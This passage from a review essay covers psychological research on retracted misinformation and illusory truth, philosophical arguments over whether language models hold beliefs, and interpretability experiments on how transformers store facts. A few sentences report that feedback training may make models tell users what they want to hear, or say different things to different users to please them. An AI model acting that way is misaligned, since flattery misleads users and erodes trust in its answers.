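Psychologists have two main explanations. On the model-updating account, a reader builds a mental representation of the whole event, called a situation model. Removing the flammable materials from the model would leave the fire unexplained, so she revises it only partly, and her old belief survives, at least in a weakened form. On the retrieval-failure account, she retains both the claim and the retraction. The claim comes to mind automatically, but recalling the retraction takes effort and sometimes fails. When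 it fails, she reasons from a memory that she would reject if she also recalled the retraction.

In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tried to test the model-updating account directly. Their 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in the river. A named informant blamed a pharmaceutical company for dumping toxic waste, and someone else later said that there was no evidence of this and that the company had complied with all standards. For each participant, the informant was either a credible journalist or an unreliable blogger, and so was the person who retracted the claim. Some participants learned about each source just before reading the statement. Others learned about it only after reading the statement and answering questions about the situation.

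The researchers asked those questions once after the accusation and again after the retraction, to measure how much each participant's understanding of the event relied on the accusation. After a 45-minute delay filled with other tasks, including reading *The Great Gatsby*, participants rated statements such as "The riverside pharmaceutical company should take responsibility for the incident".

The sources' credibility affected these final ratings only when participants knew about it before they read the statements. In that case, the informant's credibility affected the ratings entirely through how participants understood the event after the retraction, and the credibility of the person making the retraction affected them partly through that understanding. Hey and colleagues conclude that retrieval alone can't explain the effect, since participants in the late groups also knew about the sources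 long before the final test.

That result also challenges Frise's view that people decide whether to accept stored information when they retrieve it. If the participants had decided at the final test, learning late that the informant was an unreliable blogger should have mattered too. But they may have forgotten the description by then. The researchers checked that participants found the journalists more credible than the bloggers, but displayed the descriptions again beside the rating scale, so the check doesn't show what participants remembered. Everyone in the main experiment also read both the accusation and the retraction, so the experiment explains differences in how strongly participants agreed with the accusation, but doesn't measure how much more they agreed than people who had never read it.

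A simpler possibility is that some participants remember the retraction but don't accept it. *Vaccination against misinformation* describes a tendency for people to believe misinformation more than corrections, whoever issues the correction. A reader might remember that someone cleared the company and still think the company did it. Her memory and beliefs would then be consistent, because she can remember that someone denied a claim without believing the claim is false.

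An experiment would challenge Rowlands only if its participants remembered the retraction, accepted it, and still reasoned from the original claim. Their state would resemble belief in being used for inference, but it would lack commitment and a proper response to evidence. A dispositionalist might say that they partly believe the claim, while a representationalist could say that they have two conflicting representations. The continued influence of retracted claims also has limits. *Did he or didn't he?* notes mixed evidence that retracted allegations keep affecting impressions of people, perhaps because the allegation in such experiments often doesn't fit with anything else the participants read. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, an explicit reminder of the original claim reduced its influence and helped people recall the retraction. Both accounts of the continued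 influence can explain this result, since a reminder might help a reader revise her model or find the retraction later.

### Repetition and knowledge neglect

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a set of statements, perhaps rating how interesting each one is, and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali et al., 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found signs that small studies without an effect were missing from the literature. After correcting for this, it estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a small effect, and results varied widely between studies.

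The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily a person processes a statement. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They can make this mistake without ignoring anything they know, because most of these experiments use statements that participants are unlikely to know are true or false.

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, used statements that participants knew were false. For example, someone who knows that the Pacific is the largest ocean might read twice that the Atlantic is. The researchers identified what people knew from published norms and from a knowledge test given after participants had rated how true the statements were. Repetition raised the ratings even of statements that contradicted a participant's own knowledge. The researchers called this failure to use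 what one knows "knowledge neglect".

They also compared two models of how people make the judgment. In one, a person searches her knowledge first and relies on fluency only if she finds nothing. In the other, she may rely on fluency immediately, and she searches her knowledge only if she doesn't. The second model fitted the answers better. If it is correct, a person who rates the Atlantic statement too highly still has the fact about the Pacific in memory but hasn't looked for it, rather than having retrieved it and disregarded it.

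This is weak evidence that the stored fact isn't a belief. A man who knows that the library closes on Mondays may still walk there on a Monday, and nobody would conclude that he never believed it was closed. An average rating can also change without anyone coming to believe the false claim, because someone who moves from "definitely false" to "probably false" is still using what she knows. And repetition can raise the ratings of claims that contradict people's considered views, as the title of *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* indicates. If people who sincerely endorse climate science are susceptible too, susceptibility can't show that someone merely remembers the truth without believing it.

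Stronger evidence would come from people who had just retrieved the correct fact and still rated the repeated falsehood as truer. In the closest result from the meta-analysis, participants judged the truth of statements when they first read them, and repetition then raised truth ratings by only 0.10 standard deviations, an effect that might have been zero. Ye and colleagues suggest that judging a statement prompts people to use relevant knowledge and rely less on fluency. This favours the explanation that people rate repeated falsehoods as truer because they fail to retrieve the correct fact, although the benefit of the initial judgement seems to disappear after about two days.

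It is also unclear whether reading a repeated falsehood produces a belief or only a sense of familiarity. Mikell and Powell (2022), in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?*, reasoned that a belief should affect what else a person takes to be true. They wrote 24 pairs of statements about history. One false statement was that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, which implies that it took place during both world wars. Another was that no American astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986, which implies, wrongly, that the space shuttle Columbia didn't disintegrate in 2003.

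In their second experiment, 286 people rated how interesting the false statements were, knowing that some of what they read would be untrue. They later judged the implied statements, which they hadn't seen before. Reading about the Tour de France made them more inclined to think that it continued through the wars, and reading about the astronauts made them less inclined to accept the truth about Columbia. Familiarity with a topic might explain why a new statement about it seems truer, but not why a true statement seems less true. The first experiment, with 378 people, found a weaker effect in the same direction.

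Mikell and Powell suggest that people may partly believe what they read even when they have no reason to. Or participants may have remembered the statement but forgotten that it came from a list of truths and falsehoods. Either way, they drew inferences from it without any evidence that it was true. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, argue that the processes behind accurate knowledge also produce false beliefs, and that accurate knowledge and false beliefs can compete in memory. A person might therefore retain both the right answer about the oceans and a trace of the wrong one, and the wording of the question might affect which she uses.

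### Comparing several measures of the same content

To separate memory from belief, researchers ask whether a person remembers a claim, whether she thinks it is true, and what she infers from it. If they had asked only which ocean is the largest, they would have missed knowledge neglect. If they had asked only whether the company dumped the waste, they couldn't have distinguished readers who had forgotten the retraction from those who remembered it but weren't persuaded.

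A difference between memory and belief ratings may be noise. Before Clark and colleagues told participants about the fake clips, participants already rated memory above belief for 17.5 per cent of the actions they had neither performed nor seen in the video. After the debriefing, this baseline didn't change, while the figure for the fake actions rose from 15 to 42.5 per cent. The researchers needed the baseline to recognise the effect of the debriefing.

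The illusory truth effect is much smaller after an early truth judgment, which suggests that asking people about a belief can also change it. Hey and colleagues therefore asked about matters such as the health risk of drinking the water from the waterworks and the likely legal consequences. Participants could then reveal whether they still relied on the accusation without having to say whether they believed it.

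## Philosophical arguments over whether a language model can believe what it stores

### Knowing and carrying information

A simple argument that language models have beliefs has three steps. A model that reliably answers "Ouagadougou" when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso knows what the capital is. Whoever knows something believes it. So the model believes that Ouagadougou is the capital. Nearly all philosophers accept the second step, although Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel have proposed counterexamples.

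In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) discuss an argument that a language model might carry information without knowing it, but they reject the argument as too simple. A person can learn about the world from a dictionary, but it seems doubtful that the dictionary knows anything. She can also learn which animals live nearby from their tracks in the snow, and the snow certainly doesn't know about wildlife. Both only carry information. Similarly, people can learn from a language model that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso, but the model itself might not know it.

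Shanahan (2022) argues in *Talking About Large Language Models* that someone who said Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi was south of Rwanda would be using a figure of speech.

These comparisons show that something can supply correct answers without knowing them, so correct answers alone don't show that a model knows anything. But a model can often combine two facts to answer a question that neither covers, which a dictionary can't do. Whether that difference undermines the comparison depends on what belief requires.

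### The argument from truth as the standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that some states inside a language model represent the world. They then argue that in a model with only pre-training, these states still aren't beliefs:

1. A belief is defective if it is false. Someone who imagines that he is the head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has.
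2. The standard of correctness for a state inside a model depends on what the model is for.
3. A model with only pre-training is for predicting how text continues, with probabilities that match its training data.
4. So a state inside such a model is correct if it helps with those predictions, whether or not what it represents is true.
5. So none of the model's states is a belief.

The conclusion is meant to hold even if the model contains a "world model", an internal representation of the world and of the people who wrote the text. An accurate world model would probably help with prediction, but if a simpler, false one helped more, it would fully meet the standard of pre-training. Suppose nearly every pre-training text named Bobo-Dioulasso as the capital of Burkina Faso. A network that learned this would also fully meet that standard, but a person who came to believe it from the same texts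 would be wrong.

Hofweber and colleagues similarly argue that people shouldn't believe both that Paris is in France and that it isn't, because beliefs are supposed to represent the world, and the world contains no contradictions. Pre-training text contains plenty of contradictions, so they reason that a model whose only task is to learn from that text isn't obliged to be consistent.

### Tracking the truth in order to predict text

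Shanahan had written that a model doesn't really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue that this confuses a system's goal with the way it achieves the goal. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to make a profit. A language model might similarly need to distinguish true statements from false ones to predict text well. They don't claim that it must, because selection doesn't always favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs at all. They conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

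This reply doesn't fully answer Hofweber and colleagues, who accept that a model may represent the world accurately because doing so helps with prediction. They deny only that those representations should be judged by whether they are true. The investor's false beliefs are defective even if they make her money. Levinstein and Herrmann would need to show that a model's false internal states are also defective, even if they help with prediction.

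Some theories explain what a state represents by what it was selected for. On these theories, a state can have accuracy as its own standard even though the process that produced it rewarded something else. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a standard example. Toads have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Evolution favoured the state because it helped toads catch flies, and ultimately because toads that ate well had more offspring. If the state occurs when nothing is there, it is mistaken, even if the mistake does the toad no harm. Similarly, pre-training might have favoured a state inside a network because it tracked which city was the capital, and the state would then be mistaken whenever it represented the wrong one.

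Hofweber and colleagues could reply that pre-training favours states that track what people write rather than what is true. The Ouagadougou example can't settle the matter because the two coincide there, but they differ on topics where a mistake is widespread. If a network had one state that tracked the truth about such a topic and another that tracked what people usually write about it, the first would be a good candidate for a belief. This supports Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the question is largely empirical, though explaining why such a state would count as a belief still requires a philosophical theory.

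Goldstein and Levinstein cite Othello-GPT as an example of a network that learned about something it had never observed. Researchers trained the model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's activations, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

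Othello-GPT built a representation of the board because this helped it predict the next move. An accurate representation is useful in Othello because the position completely determines which moves are legal. But a country's capital doesn't determine what people write about it in the same way, since authors make mistakes, tell lies and write fiction. Other researchers also found that Othello-GPT relied partly on thousands of separate rules of thumb, so its representation of the board doesn't fully explain its predictions.

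Some critics allow that a model might have beliefs but think they would be about words, not the world. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) contends that, because training is entirely about predicting tokens, any beliefs a model has are about statistical relations between tokens. The model in the running example would then believe that the word "Ouagadougou" tends to follow certain other words, but have no belief about the city. Shanahan insists on the same distinction, since knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is different from knowing "that twinkle twinkle little", which makes no sense.

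Shanahan's example shows that knowing which words follow others isn't the same as knowing a fact, but a model could have both kinds of knowledge. If the purpose of training determined what a model's beliefs were about, evolution would seem to do the same for people, which would implausibly make all human beliefs about reproduction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution favours whatever helps organisms pass on their genes, yet humans track the truth in at least some areas. It is also doubtful that current assistants are trained only for prediction, because post-training rewards other qualities in their answers.

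### Whether training for truthfulness makes a difference

Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can give a model beliefs. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model's weights to raise the predicted ratings of its answers. If the raters reward truthful answers, the model's internal states gain the further task of helping it answer truthfully. A false state then fails at part of its task, so these states can be beliefs.

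They allow for two other ways a model could acquire truth as a standard. A camera might make the model's states respond to what is in front of it, as human beliefs respond to what people see. Or developers might train the model on text they chose because it was true. Text that merely happened to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are supposed to do.

They also acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the model may acquire the standard of agreeing with the raters. A camera likewise shows only how things appear. But human beliefs face a similar difficulty, since people learn about the world from their senses and from other people, and both can mislead. It is unclear why an indirect connection with the truth would be enough for people but not for a model.

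A more serious problem is that raters reward several qualities at once. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the method as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If a false but flattering answer receives a high rating, the state that produced it has served one aim of post-training and failed another. Shanahan thinks this kind of training makes little difference to what a model does, because the model still predicts likely text, though it now favours text that raters would approve of. He imagines a politician whom half the public loves and half despises. After raters have rewarded neutral answers, the model might call him "a well-known politician", which is true, but which the raters chose for its tact.

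It is also unclear how post-training would affect a fact that no rater ever saw in an answer. The capital of Burkina Faso, which the model probably learned in pre-training, may be such a fact. Hofweber and colleagues could say that post-training gives a new task to every state that contributes to the model's answers, just as evolution gave eyes the task of seeing things that no ancestor ever saw. But post-training might mostly change how the network uses stored facts rather than the facts themselves, which experiments could test. If so, it would be more natural to say that the model forms a belief when it uses the fact in an answer, much as people do on Frise's account of recall.

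The argument's most awkward consequence is that two identical models could differ in whether they have beliefs. Shanahan imagines producing a language model entirely through human ratings, starting from random tokens and using an astronomical number of raters, and thinks its abilities would eventually be comparable to those of a model with ordinary pre-training. Suppose that the raters rewarded truth and that, by coincidence, the two models ended up with the same weights. They would give the same answers and compute them in the same way. But according to Hofweber and colleagues, only the one that people had trained for truthfulness could have beliefs. Similarly, a model trained on encyclopedias could believe what it learned if people chose them for their accuracy, but not if they chose them for their neat formatting.

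Some philosophers will accept this. A heart is for pumping blood because of its evolutionary history, and an identical lump of tissue that formed by chance arguably isn't for anything. But anyone who wants to predict a model's behavior from its beliefs has no reason to distinguish the two models. For that purpose, it is better to look for belief in how the models behave.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

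Schwitzgebel argues in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that deep facts about a creature's construction or history don't determine what it believes. He calls this view "superficialism", and his own version of it is a form of dispositionalism. He argues that people care about one another's beliefs because they care about how others are disposed to act, think and feel. If a woman and her friend acted, thought and felt alike but had very different inner workings, philosophers could decide to say that the woman "believes" things while her friend "schmelieves" them. But people would soon need a word for what the two have in common and would use it for nearly every ordinary purpose, and Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word.

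Because he counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, Schwitzgebel thinks that a system without any would at best be an in-between case of a believer. He proposes the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the right behaviour and the right connections between cognitive states. A model would have the belief* that Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso if it met roughly these conditions:

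- It consistently says so when asked.
- It often draws on the fact when it is relevant, for instance when helping someone write to the government.
- It rarely denies the fact or claims not to know it.
- It draws obvious conclusions from the fact together with its other beliefs*.
- It does all this fairly stably unless it receives evidence that the capital is somewhere else.

These conditions cover commitment, use in inference and action, and response to evidence, but they don't require truth to be the standard of correctness. A model that met them after pre-training alone would have the belief* just as much as one trained for truthfulness.

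In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that language models didn't generally meet these conditions, although they came close enough on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He had asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that it was cobalt. He also found that ChatGPT 4.5 gave no settled answer on whether waffles are better than eggs. More capable models have since replaced both, so his examples are poor evidence about current models' abilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that it may not be useful to describe early models as having beliefs, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for such descriptions to predict their behaviour well. The paper doesn't claim to settle whether they really have beliefs,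 and notes that a sceptic could accept all of its results and still deny that they do.

Interpretationists also look to behaviour, but they attribute beliefs and desires together. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. A system has both if they best explain sufficiently complex behaviour. The single answer "Ouagadougou" is weak evidence, because it shows little about what the model is trying to achieve. Suppose instead that a model with email access must get a letter to the government of Burkina Faso. It looks up ministries in Ouagadougou, rejects an address in Bobo-Dioulasso as a regional office, and tries another ministry when its first message bounces. An interpretationist could explain these steps by saying that the model wants to reach the government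 and believes the government is in Ouagadougou.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that models represent the world, because there is good evidence that they meet the conditions set by several leading theories of representation. They are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires. Their evidence about planning includes GPT-3 and GPT-4 playing games that involve cooperation and bargaining. The 2026 version of their paper also considers agents that write and test software over many steps, which they regard as striking new evidence. But they note that users set these agents' goals and that the agents begin each session without memories of earlier ones. Saving notes for the next session would partly remove the second concern. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs and desires, because small changes in a prompt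 can produce very different behaviour.

Shanahan was more cautious in 2022, when he was writing mainly about simple question-answering systems. He held that a system can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can update them using evidence from that world, and he said that a language model alone has no access to such evidence. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, and never meant that systems built on language models can't have beliefs. His main example is a person who is asked whether a pot is full of water, goes over to look, and reports back, which a simple chatbot can't do. He thinks the word becomes gradually more appropriate as a system gains vision, the ability to retrieve web pages or run programs, and finally a real or virtual body. By that measure, the word already fits assistants that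 search the web and use software better than it fits the chatbots he first wrote about, though these assistants are still far from the human case.

### Measuring commitment from a model's answers

If a model does have beliefs, it should be possible to say how strong they are. The probability that it gives to "Ouagadougou" as the next word won't do, since that is a probability about text. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model whether the proposition is true. They add up the probabilities of all the ways it might say yes, and do the same for all the ways it might say no. They then define the model's credence in the proposition as:

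credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

Suppose a model is asked whether Ouagadougou is the capital of Burkina Faso. It gives a total probability of 0.72 to "yes" and equivalent answers, 0.08 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.20 to replies that avoid the question. Its credence is then 0.72 divided by 0.80, the total for yes and no answers, which is 0.9. Evasive replies are left out so that they don't count as doubt.

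The formula produces a number for any language model, including one with only pre-training, which by Hofweber and colleagues' own argument has no beliefs. So it can measure the strength of a belief only if the model has beliefs. They also acknowledge that the formula fails for a model that can lie. Because it depends on a direct question, it can't distinguish a stored belief from a disposition to believe, just as a direct question couldn't in the case of the closed library.

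### Four standards for a belief inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein instead propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth. This would be a mechanism by which the network marks a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the mark to work out its output. Researchers can test whether a person thinks Ouagadougou is more likely than Bobo-Dioulasso to be the capital of Burkina Faso by offering her a dollar for betting on the right city. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it's unclear whether it would care about money if it could. But researchers can examine and alter every activation in a network, which they can't do with a brain.

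"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" proposes four criteria for treating a model's internal representation of truth as a belief. The representation is accurate if it mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false. It is coherent if its classifications are consistent, so that, for example, it doesn't mark both a sentence and its negation as true. It is uniform if it works the same way across subjects, and it meets the fourth criterion, use, if the model relies on it to produce its output. All four are matters of degree, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

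Herrmann and Levinstein's standards correspond only loosely to the four marks of belief. Use is nearly the same in both lists, except that they look for it inside the network. Coherence bears on commitment, because a model that marks both Ouagadougou and Bobo-Dioulasso as the only capital of Burkina Faso isn't clearly committed to either. Uniformity also bears on commitment, because a network that marked truth in one way for geography and in an unrelated way for chemistry would less clearly have a single attitude of taking things to be true.

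Being accurate is different from having truth as the standard of correctness. A person's beliefs about astrology may all be false and still be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues would say that a representation wasn't a belief if it was highly accurate because accuracy happened to help with prediction. None of the four standards directly requires a response to evidence. A representation could be accurate, coherent, uniform and useful when researchers tested it and never change afterwards, whatever the model read.

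No single standard would be enough. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a property such as being "true and commonly believed" can satisfy the same basic rule of probability as truth, because the probabilities that a sentence has the property and that it lacks it always add up to one. A coherence test could therefore find this property instead of truth. Accuracy would help distinguish the two, but only if the test included truths that few people believe.

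### Who would hold the belief

There are at least three candidates for the believer, though people usually speak of "the model" as the one that believes. The first is the model itself, meaning the network with its trained weights. The second is a single running session, meaning the weights together with one conversation. The third is a persona, the character that a model's answers express, such as a helpful assistant or a villain in a story.

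Whether the believer is the model or the session matters because many sessions use the same weights at once, each with its own context. Suppose one user gives a model a convincing fake news report that the government of Burkina Faso has moved to Bobo-Dioulasso, and another user gives it no such report. When both users ask for the capital, the model may answer "Bobo-Dioulasso" in the first session and "Ouagadougou" in the second. If the model is the believer, it seems to hold contradictory beliefs. If each session is a separate believer, the two sessions simply disagree, as two people might.

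Goldstein and Levinstein suggest dealing with instability by treating each session as a separate agent. A session in which a model plays chess has the goal of winning, and no goal concerning the poem the model is writing in another session. They also suggest that the model might instead have one stable goal across sessions, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different users to achieve it. If so, its answers may not reflect its beliefs, and asking it directly would be a poor way to learn what it believes.

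Treating sessions separately also helps answer an objection based on the work of Grace Helton, who argues that a genuine belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence against it. A model's weights don't change while people use it, so one might conclude that it can't revise its beliefs and therefore has none. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can learn from its context and so change its beliefs within a session. They suggest that the weights hold stored representations and the activations hold occurrent ones. If Helton is right, only the occurrent representations might count as beliefs, even though the weights would still guide the model's answers.

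A model might believe what it stores even if it can't permanently revise it. Some people with severe amnesia can't form new long-term memories. Such a person might hear that a country has moved its capital, accept the news, forget it within minutes and name the old capital again. It would be odd to deny that she believed the old city was the capital before she heard the news. The comparison is not decisive, because she could once have revised her belief, whereas an ordinary session never changes a model's weights.

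The third candidate, the persona, matters when a model writes as a character. Shanahan notes that people can use words such as "believes" more freely if they describe a model as playing a role. For example, a model might write dialogue in which a confused diplomat insists that Bobo-Dioulasso is the capital of Burkina Faso. The diplomat believes this within the story, but the model can still write that he is wrong. The ordinary assistant might also be a character that post-training has made the default. The commitment to Ouagadougou as the capital would then belong to the assistant character, but the information would be stored in the model's weights and also used to write the diplomat's lines.

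Correcting an assistant in conversation therefore affects only one of these possible believers, the session, while retraining the weights can affect every session and persona.

### Applying the accounts of human memory

If Rowlands is right that semantic memories are beliefs, a model that has a semantic memory of Burkina Faso's capital believes that it is Ouagadougou. But a critic can deny that a model has semantic memory in his sense, and say that it only carries information, as a dictionary does. Carruthers's version, on which a stored belief guides action by combining with a desire, makes it clearer what would settle the disagreement. It matters whether a model has anything like desires, the part of the question that Goldstein and Levinstein leave most open. If a stored fact guided action in this way, a lasting correction to it should change the model's plans as well as its answers to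 quiz questions.

On Bernecker's view, a model could remember the capital without believing anything. His two conditions for memory are truth and a causal link with the past. A pre-trained model might meet them if it represented the fact while training on the relevant texts and the resulting changes to its weights now produce a similar representation. Hofweber and colleagues' argument would then rule out belief but not memory. However, a falsehood wouldn't count as a memory, even if the network had learned and stored it in the same way. Engineers who want to find and correct falsehoods in a model would therefore need a broader term than Bernecker's "memory".

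Frise's doubt about stored beliefs also applies to language models. A model's weights may link Burkina Faso to Ouagadougou because of atlases in its training data and to Bobo-Dioulasso because of a short story, and the question and context then help determine which city it names. A representationalist who accepted Frise's view could say that the model has a disposition to believe and forms a belief, if at all, only when it answers. A D-belief requires a disposition to think that one already believed the fact. A model's statement that it knew the capital all along might make it seem to have a D-belief, but the model may only be repeating what people usually say, so the statement is poor evidence of what it had stored.

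Watts's view best fits the ability reading of the running example. The model would retain a skill for producing the right name, but it could still have a belief if it then relied on that name, for instance by sending the letter to Ouagadougou. Someone who wanted to change the belief would have to change the skill, and the weights that produce it might also help the model name the capitals of Mali and Niger.

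## Experiments on how models store and recall facts

### The feed-forward layer as a memory

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer adds something to every vector. One part of a layer, called attention, moves information between positions. In "The capital of Burkina Faso is", attention can bring information about "capital" and "Faso" to the position of "is", where the network predicts the next word. The other part, the feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for stored facts.

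Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, argue that a feed-forward layer works like a memory made of pairs. Each pair has a key, which responds to a certain pattern in the text so far, and a value, which makes certain next words more likely. If x is the vector at one position, k₁, k₂ and so on are the keys, and v₁, v₂ and so on are the values, the layer computes

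FF(x) = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ) vₙ

Multiplying the corresponding numbers in x and k and adding up the results gives x · k, which measures how well the input matches a key. The function f usually turns negative numbers into zero, so a key that doesn't match contributes nothing.

Suppose a tiny network has vectors of only three numbers, which record whether the text mentions Burkina Faso, a capital, and Mali. For "The capital of Burkina Faso is", x is (1, 1, 0). Suppose also that each value holds only two scores, one for "Ouagadougou" and one for "Bamako".

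| Key | Match, x · k | After f | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (3, 0) | (6, 0) |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (−1, 0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

The contributions add up to (6, 2), which favours "Ouagadougou". The second key is for the capital of Mali, but it matches a little because the sentence mentions a capital. In a real network, the values are vectors of the same length as x, and a final step converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

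Geva and colleagues studied what keys respond to in a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They chose 160 keys at random, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". Keys in the upper layers more often responded to a topic, such as television shows.

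The values were harder to interpret. The researchers checked whether the word each value ranked highest matched the next word in the text that most strongly activated its key. This almost never happened in the lower layers, and it happened up to 3.5 per cent of the time in the upper layers. That is far above the chance rate of 0.0004 per cent, but it hardly suggests that each pair stores a single fact. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs in a layer at once, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top-ranked word was not the top-ranked word of any single pair. A model that could name a country's capital probably combined many pairs to do so.

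### Recalling a capital step by step

A key that responds to "Burkina Faso" might still play no part in the answer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore developed causal tracing, which tests whether a particular activation helps to produce a fact. It involves running the network three times on the same sentence:

1. In the clean run, the network reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record all its activations.
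2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, here "Burkina Faso", so that the network usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but reset one activation to its value from the clean run.

Suppose the network gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 0.60 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run. If resetting the activation at "Faso" in one middle layer raises the probability to 0.35, the reset recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

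Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Resetting the activation at the last token of the subject in layer 15, about a third of the way up the network, recovered 8.7 points. Resetting only the feed-forward output at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and resetting only the attention output recovered up to 1.6. The researchers suggest that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall properties of the subject as soon as the network has processed its name, and that attention later carries them to the end of the sentence. They tested the idea further by editing the weights.

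Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, looked more closely at how the network gets from the subject to the answer. They tested GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, each on about 1,200 questions that it answered correctly. They blocked the final position from receiving information from other parts of the sentence, a few layers at a time, to see at which layers this spoiled the answer. If "The capital of Burkina Faso is" works like their examples, the model recalls the answer in three stages.

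First, the early feed-forward layers add a lot of information about the country to the vector at "Faso", perhaps including its region, languages and cities. The researchers estimated this by converting these vectors into lists of words. Close to half of the 50 highest-ranked words for the vector at the end of a subject's name also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

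Second, information about the requested relation moves from the words "The capital of" to the position of "is". Third, attention in higher layers uses that information to extract "Ouagadougou" from the enriched vector at "Faso". Blocking access to the subject at this stage lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60 per cent. In 68 per cent of GPT-2's answers, the output of at least one attention layer ranked the correct word first. Before extraction, the correct word had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy an answer that already ranked first there.

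The two studies disagree about where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues place it in the middle feed-forward layers. Geva and colleagues think the early feed-forward layers hold much of it, but they also found that attention weights can link a subject directly to an attribute. In GPT-2, they identified such a link in 30 per cent of the cases in which attention extracted the answer. Causal tracing shows where the network needs information to answer, but the network might also store that information elsewhere.

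When a model is asked for the capital of Burkina Faso, the country's name activates a large set of associations, and the rest of the question selects one. Neither study found anything like a stored sentence saying that Ouagadougou is the capital. This resembles Watts's view that people reconstruct facts when they need them, though a representationalist could count the links in the weights as a stored representation.

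### Facts or patterns of expression

Dai and colleagues, who introduced the term "knowledge neuron" in 2022, made the stronger claim that they could trace a fact such as Canada's capital to between two and five neurons, each a single key-value pair. They identified these neurons by measuring how much each one contributed to the correct answer, then showed that switching them off made that answer less likely.

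In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. English speakers say "this horse" but "these horses", and the researchers looked for neurons that helped the model BERT choose the right word. One neuron appeared in the results for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93 per cent of the nouns paired with "this" and 75 per cent of those paired with "that". These neurons were in the same layers as the supposed knowledge neurons, and the search localised grammar about as precisely as it localised facts.

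This doesn't by itself show that the neurons store no facts, since the same mechanism could store both grammar and facts. A more serious problem emerged when the researchers switched off the plural neuron. Words such as "these" and "several" became less likely, as expected, but so did "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun but occurs more often with plural ones. The neuron seemed to track which words often occur together rather than the grammatical rule. A "Burkina Faso" neuron might similarly track which words often appear near the country's name.

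Switching the neurons off also rarely changed the model's final choice. For grammar, it reversed at most 5.2 per cent of choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which the method succeeded between 1.7 and 47.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts. They conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

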